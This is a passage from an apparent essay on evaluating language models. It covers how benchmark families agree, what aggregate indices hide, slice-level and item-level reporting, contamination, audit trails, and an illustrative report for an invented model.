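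Direct comparisons of the same models on MMLU, SWE-bench and Arena are scarce, but several studies offer indirect evidence. *TRUEBench* (2025), a test of office-assistant tasks, ranked models much as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro did (correlations above 0.9) and somewhat less like Chatbot Arena (0.74). If those are Spearman correlations for the same models, the correlation between either exam and Arena could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.96. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of conversations in European languages, produced a ranking closer to Arena's than to GPQA Diamond's, but it compared only five models, and the difference amounts to one of the ten possible pairs.

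Benchmark scores and human votes agree better when they cover the same thing. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of models for Basque, average scores on Basque benchmarks had a correlation above 0.80 with people's votes on Basque answers. The correlation with those votes was weaker and not statistically significant for English benchmarks, and on average there was none for Spanish benchmarks.

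*League of LLMs* (2025) had models judge one another. Its programming ranking correlated at 0.93 with LiveCodeBench and 0.81 with HumanEval. Both test short programs, so these correlations are weak evidence about repairs to a large repository. In general, the three families probably agree about which models are much better than others, but when models are close, scores in one family are a poor guide to scores in another. A developer can also tune a model for one family alone, as Meta apparently did with Llama 4 on Arena.

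### When one number is enough

A buyer choosing one model has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses, and a published weighting of the benchmarks is easier to criticise than a vague overall impression. Some researchers prefer not to average. In *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian*, Nissim, Croce and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 95 sub-tasks and declined to name an overall winner. That suits researchers who want to understand the models, but a company choosing among them would still have to decide which sub-tasks matter most.

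Combining benchmarks also reduces noise. Suppose each of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index has a standard error of three points and the errors are independent. With the index's weights, the total has a standard error of

$$3 \times \sqrt{4(0.15)^2 + 3(0.10)^2 + 2(0.05)^2} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

An index is useful for ruling out models that are far behind, or for tracking progress over years in which individual tests become saturated. It is also a reasonable guide for someone who wants a general assistant for varied, low-stakes work and can check the answers.

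It works badly when a rare mistake is expensive. Suppose a hospital's model handles 10,000 requests, 100 of them about drug doses. An ordinary mistake costs $1 to put right, and a wrong dose costs $1,000:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary requests | 495 (5%) | 693 (7%) |
| Errors on dose requests | 10 (10%) | 1 (1%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.95% | 93.06% |
| Cost of errors | $10,495 | $1,693 |

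Model A is more accurate overall, but its mistakes cost six times as much. Strict marking within a benchmark only partly solves this. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a safety rule, but the benchmark makes up 5% of the index, so a model that broke a rule on every task would lose at most five points.

An index can also mislead users whose work differs from its mix of tasks. In his online gallery of models, Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on the Intelligence Index. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A rival that scored 30 in every category would have a higher total. But for a firm whose work is 80% knowledge work and 20% coding, Mistral's weighted score would be 0.8 × 40.6 + 0.2 × 18.9 = 36.3, compared with the rival's 30.

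Both organisations publish narrower indices for such users. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights benchmarks by how often each capability comes up in a profession, so its finance and accounting index gives 30% to AA-Briefcase and 25% to business knowledge. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. New weights can't make up for missing tasks, so a Polish law firm could reweight the Intelligence Index and still learn very little about how well a model drafts contracts in Polish.

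## What should be published with a score so that hidden failures show?

Most papers that introduce a benchmark give scores for parts of it, but few give any idea of how much those scores could vary by chance. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 80% had sub-scores, for levels of difficulty for example, but only 16% had uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. So at least 64% had sub-scores and no measure of uncertainty. (These shares are approximate, because the review's yes and no counts for sub-scores add up to 454.)

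The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark creators. They should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. The advice on errors is most relevant to hidden failures. Creators should count the common kinds of mistake and check whether something other than the tested ability, such as the required answer format, is causing them. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came without this analysis. Other researchers later sorted models' mistakes on it by type, which helped them improve the models.

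Papers on agent benchmarks leave out more than papers on older, simpler tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. They couldn't tell which to cite after an afternoon of reading. They rated twelve benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described the benchmark version, harness, model settings, costs and failures. The four papers on older tests averaged 0.66, and the eight on agents averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. The averages are rough because one person did all the rating in a single pass, but it is easy to check whether a paper gives a cost.

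### Slices and the worst slice

A developer should choose the slices before running the test, and publish the number of items and an interval for each one. The hospital's collapse on drug doses would then have been obvious, because 9 right out of 30 is far too low to be explained by chance. Slices should follow the ways people will use the model. For a repair benchmark, they might be based on programming language and estimated task time, and for Arena, on the language and profession behind the prompt.

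Readers may still miss the important row in a long table, so the score for the worst subset should appear beside the mean. A measure of evenness such as HARMONY can indicate that an average hides uneven performance, but it doesn't identify which tasks a buyer should avoid.

The worst slice's score is low partly by chance, because it was selected as the lowest. Even if a model's true accuracy is 90% on every slice, the lowest of 33 slice scores will average about 77% with 30 items per slice, and about 86% with 300. Developers who publish a worst-slice score should therefore also report the size of that slice and the number of slices they looked at.

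### Changes from the previous model

An average also hides how many results changed between the old model and the new one. Developers should publish how many items only the new model gets right and how many only the old model got right, overall and for each slice.

SWE-bench's maintainers publish a verdict on every task for most entries in their rankings, so outsiders can compare entries task by task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, used these verdicts to compare 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified. The top two each resolved 396 of the 500 tasks, but each resolved 18 that the other did not. The equal scores hide these 36 differing results, which could matter to a company whose work resembles those tasks.

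They then made a paired comparison of each of the top thirty entries with its neighbour in the ranking. A typical pair disagreed on 61 tasks, so a lead of less than about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{61} \approx 15 \text{ tasks}$$

could easily be chance. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. On the original set of 2,294 tasks, where the entries' scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs did. The test can evidently find differences where they are large enough. Liu and colleagues recommend publishing groups of similar systems in place of exact ranks. That is better than a strict order, although two systems in one group may still differ in ways that 500 tasks can't detect.

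### Runs, harness and limits

For repeated runs, the only scores a developer needs to publish are the average and the share of items the model got right every time. A large gap between them means the model is unreliable on tasks it can sometimes do. The developer also has to state how it combined the runs, because a score that counts the best of ten attempts measures something different from an average of ten.

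Most SWE-bench entries are based on one run. Five combinations of harness and model appear more than once in the Verified ranking, and scores for the same combination differ by 13 to 116 tasks, or 2.6 to 23 percentage points. Some of that difference comes from changes to the harness between submissions, so it overstates how much a single system's score varies by chance. Because of these changes, a harness needs a version number as well as a name.

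Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for a record of the harness that includes its version, the instructions it gives the model, the tools, the limits on steps and time, and an exact copy of the software environment. They also ask for the date of the run, since a company can change the model behind a name without telling anyone. These details help a reader distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of time, money or space.

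Evaluators should report unfinished runs separately. Liu and colleagues advise them to decide beforehand whether a timeout counts as a failure, and to publish the number of missing results. Evaluators should also say how many tasks they ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it "silent subsetting" when evaluators test on only part of a benchmark, usually to save money, without saying so.

### Results for every item

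If outsiders have the result for every item, they can calculate scores for subsets that a developer didn't report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, used average scores because item results weren't available for many benchmarks. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the items, test conditions, answers and scores together. Its collection, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. One of the paper's examples is a test of simple deduction from a set called bAbI. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of.

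The researchers grouped 1,000 of these items by how different models had done on them. The groups largely matched the answer word. One contained only items with the answer "sheep", and 326 of the 329 items in another had the answer "wolf". Models' scores therefore seem to depend on which animal they tend to name as well as on deduction. A benchmark's publishers would be unlikely to think of reporting a separate score for each animal.

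### Finding slices that nobody chose

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, applies the same idea across benchmarks. The method has five steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and record every pass and failure.
2. Fill any gap with the model's average result.
3. Group tasks that the same models fail, giving a little weight to similarity of meaning.
4. Have a language model read five examples from each group and name the group.
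5. Use the groups to choose tasks for testing another model.

Saban started with results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, including MMLU and two sets of short programming problems. He kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models failed. The method sorted these tasks into 25 groups, most of which mixed tasks from several benchmarks.

To test whether the groups were useful, he left out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups without it, and tried to rank its weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the estimated ranking had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.81 with the full ranking, compared with 0.64 for tasks spread across the six benchmarks and 0.34 for random tasks. With 100 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked about as well as using the groups, so the groups mainly help when only a few tasks can be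 run.

Some of the groups may reflect marking faults. All the leading models failed 356 of the 500 MMLU questions and 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, one of the programming sets. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU three years earlier, so faulty prompts or marking are a much more likely cause than a lack of knowledge. A shared fault would also explain why, as Saban reports, MMLU questions and MBPP tasks ended up in the same groups. Someone has to read the items in a group before treating the group as evidence of a weakness.

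### Why a discovered slice needs new items

The results used to find a weak slice can't also confirm that the model is weak there. In the extreme case, a model has 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, and an evaluator groups the 100 it got wrong. The model's accuracy on that group is 0%, whatever the questions are about. A clustering program also uses failures to draw group boundaries, though to a lesser degree, so the failure rate inside them will look too high.

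An evaluator can check a discovered group fairly by writing down what its items have in common, collecting new items that fit the description, and testing the model on those. Suppose a hospital's model fails 12 of 15 questions in such a group, all about adjusting doses for kidney disease, but gets 24 of 40 new questions of that kind right. The 95% interval for its accuracy on such questions runs from 45% to 74%. If the model scores 90% elsewhere, the weakness is real, but much milder than the 20% accuracy in the original group suggested.

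Saban rightly treats a result from one of his smallest groups as a hypothesis that needs a larger test. In a separate test of long conversations, DeepSeek-v3.2 succeeded on a group of ten that the GPT and Claude models mostly failed. A larger test would need material like the 1,203 new tasks he had GPT-5.4 write, which were aimed at groups from the main study.

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict each word in a large collection of documents, then looks for kinds of words on which one model does better. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size were almost equal on average, yet these pairs had more distinct differences than any others in the study. For instance, one model was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and the other at commas. Tjuatja and Neubig also checked some of their findings on new text.

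They picked eight such differences and had the two 13-billion-parameter models write 500 new texts each. They expected the model that was better at predicting a string to write it more often. Six of the eight predictions held at the 5% significance level. This support is indirect, because writing a string more often isn't the same as predicting it better. But a pattern that existed only in the original documents would probably have failed the test.

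### An audit trail for the benchmark

Even a complete set of item results can mislead if the items are faulty. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Beside each score, the publisher would give:

- the results of any review, including which items reviewers removed
- requirements that the tests enforce but the task doesn't state
- checks for leaked items or solutions
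- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

With the list of hidden requirements, a reader could see that a model may have failed the Pylint task only because it didn't name a function get_annotation. Evaluators shouldn't simply give the model that list, though, because it would then have fewer design decisions to make, as is the case with the added requirements in SWE-bench Pro.

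*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes a check for leakage that others could copy. The researchers took 20 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified and ran two web searches for each, one for its identifier and one for a distinctive phrase from its description. They checked the top ten results for the task and its solution. They treated a hit as only a lead until a person had checked the source, and recorded missing evidence as "unknown" rather than as a clean result. Such a search can show that the answer is available, but not that a model has learned it.

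The second score would be the most useful part for a buyer. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it from the company's audit of Pro, because the audit didn't name the broken tasks. The score also depends on who does the audit, as OpenAI's two differing reviews showed. Reviewers should settle the list of broken tasks before they see the models' results. Otherwise, a developer could find faults mainly in the tasks its own model fails.

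Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe how it had chosen or checked the tasks. A gain of 4.6 points is about five tasks if the test has 100, and 46 if it has 1,000. OpenAI could easily publish the number of tasks without revealing any answers.

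### Private and public tests

The main objection to publishing items is that they will end up in developers' training data. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites GSM1k, a new set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, on which some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower than on GSM8K. But if the items stay private, outsiders can't look for wrong answer keys or unfair tests.

Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam. Before the exam, the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Developers submit their final models, and the organisers run them all in one harness on tasks nobody outside has seen. Afterwards, the organisers release the tasks and grading code to everyone. The hash proves that the tasks didn't change, but not that they were fair or that nobody leaked them. For a commercial model, the organisers would also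 have to send the tasks to the developer's servers. Each exam works only once, so somebody has to keep writing new ones.

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its live items private but publishes its method, its results and ten to twenty unused grammar items per language. Readers can judge the style of the questions but can't check the answer key for the live items. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) suggests releasing items in an encoded form that a model can answer but not learn from. Its near-term version relies on a standard set of shared encoding models, which researchers would first have to establish.

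New test questions are not a perfect safeguard either, because a model that does well on them may still have trained on old ones. *Gaperon* reports that models deliberately trained on several benchmarks' test questions also scored higher on some benchmarks left out of that training, by up to 17 points on CareQA.

Publishers can resolve much of the conflict by releasing results separately from questions. To compare two models, readers need only an identifier, a slice label and a pass or fail for each item. Publishers can release these while keeping the questions private for a year or two, and independent reviewers can inspect the questions in the meantime. The results already exist, so the extra work is mostly formatting and checking. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, but a developer could repeat only the slices where an occasional mistake matters.

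Slices create problems of their own. Small ones are noisy: by Liu and colleagues' estimate, a test with 50 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 23 points between two separately tested systems. Developers can also choose the flattering ones. If two models are equally good and a developer compares them on 20 independent slices, the chance that its own model looks significantly better on at least one is

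$$1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$$

Publishing a dated list of slices before the test makes this much harder. It would be better still if the benchmark's maintainers chose the list, because a developer may know its model's weaknesses before any official test.

### A model report

The table describes three tests of a new version of an invented model. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and the direct votes exclude ties.

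| | Exam | Repair tasks | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 91.0% of 1,000 questions (89% to 93%) | 65.0% of 400 tasks (60% to 70%) | 1,480 from 16,000 votes (1,474 to 1,486) |
| Slices chosen in advance | Five subjects, 200 questions each | Python (160 tasks), Go (120), TypeScript (120) | Six languages |
| Worst slice | Law: 78% (72% to 83%) | TypeScript: 40% (32% to 49%) | Polish: rank spread 15 to 38, against 6 to 13 overall |
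| Change from old version | 46 gained, 34 lost: +1.2 points (−0.6 to +3.0) | 38 gained, 22 lost: +4.0 points (+0.2 to +7.8) | Won 54% of 2,000 direct votes (52% to 56%) |
| Change on worst slice | 4 gained, 24 lost: −10.0 points (−15.0 to −5.0) | 5 gained, 14 lost: −7.5 points (−14.5 to −0.5) | Won 38% of 150 direct votes (31% to 46%) |
| Repeated runs | 86.2% right in all five | 53.0% resolved in all three | None: one vote per prompt |
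| Harness and limits | Written answers, options shuffled; 6 answers cut off | Named harness and version, $3 per task; 14 timeouts counted as failures | Same model and instructions as the public version |
| Faults and second score | 40 faulty questions; 93.0% on the other 960 | 60 broken tasks; 70.0% on the other 340 | 9% of votes were "both are bad"; 1,471 after adjusting for style |
| Leakage or selection | 310 questions found online: 93.9% on those, 89.7% on the rest | All fixes are public; no run opened one | Four variants tested privately; 1,474 from the 9,000 votes since release |

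The line about private variants is there because Singh and colleagues found developers publishing the best of many scores.

All three headline results favour the new version, but a law firm should probably keep the old one. The drop in law remains significant after correcting for five subjects, as does the Polish result after correcting for six languages. The drop in TypeScript is not significant after correcting for three programming languages, so a company that works in TypeScript should try both versions on new tasks before switching.
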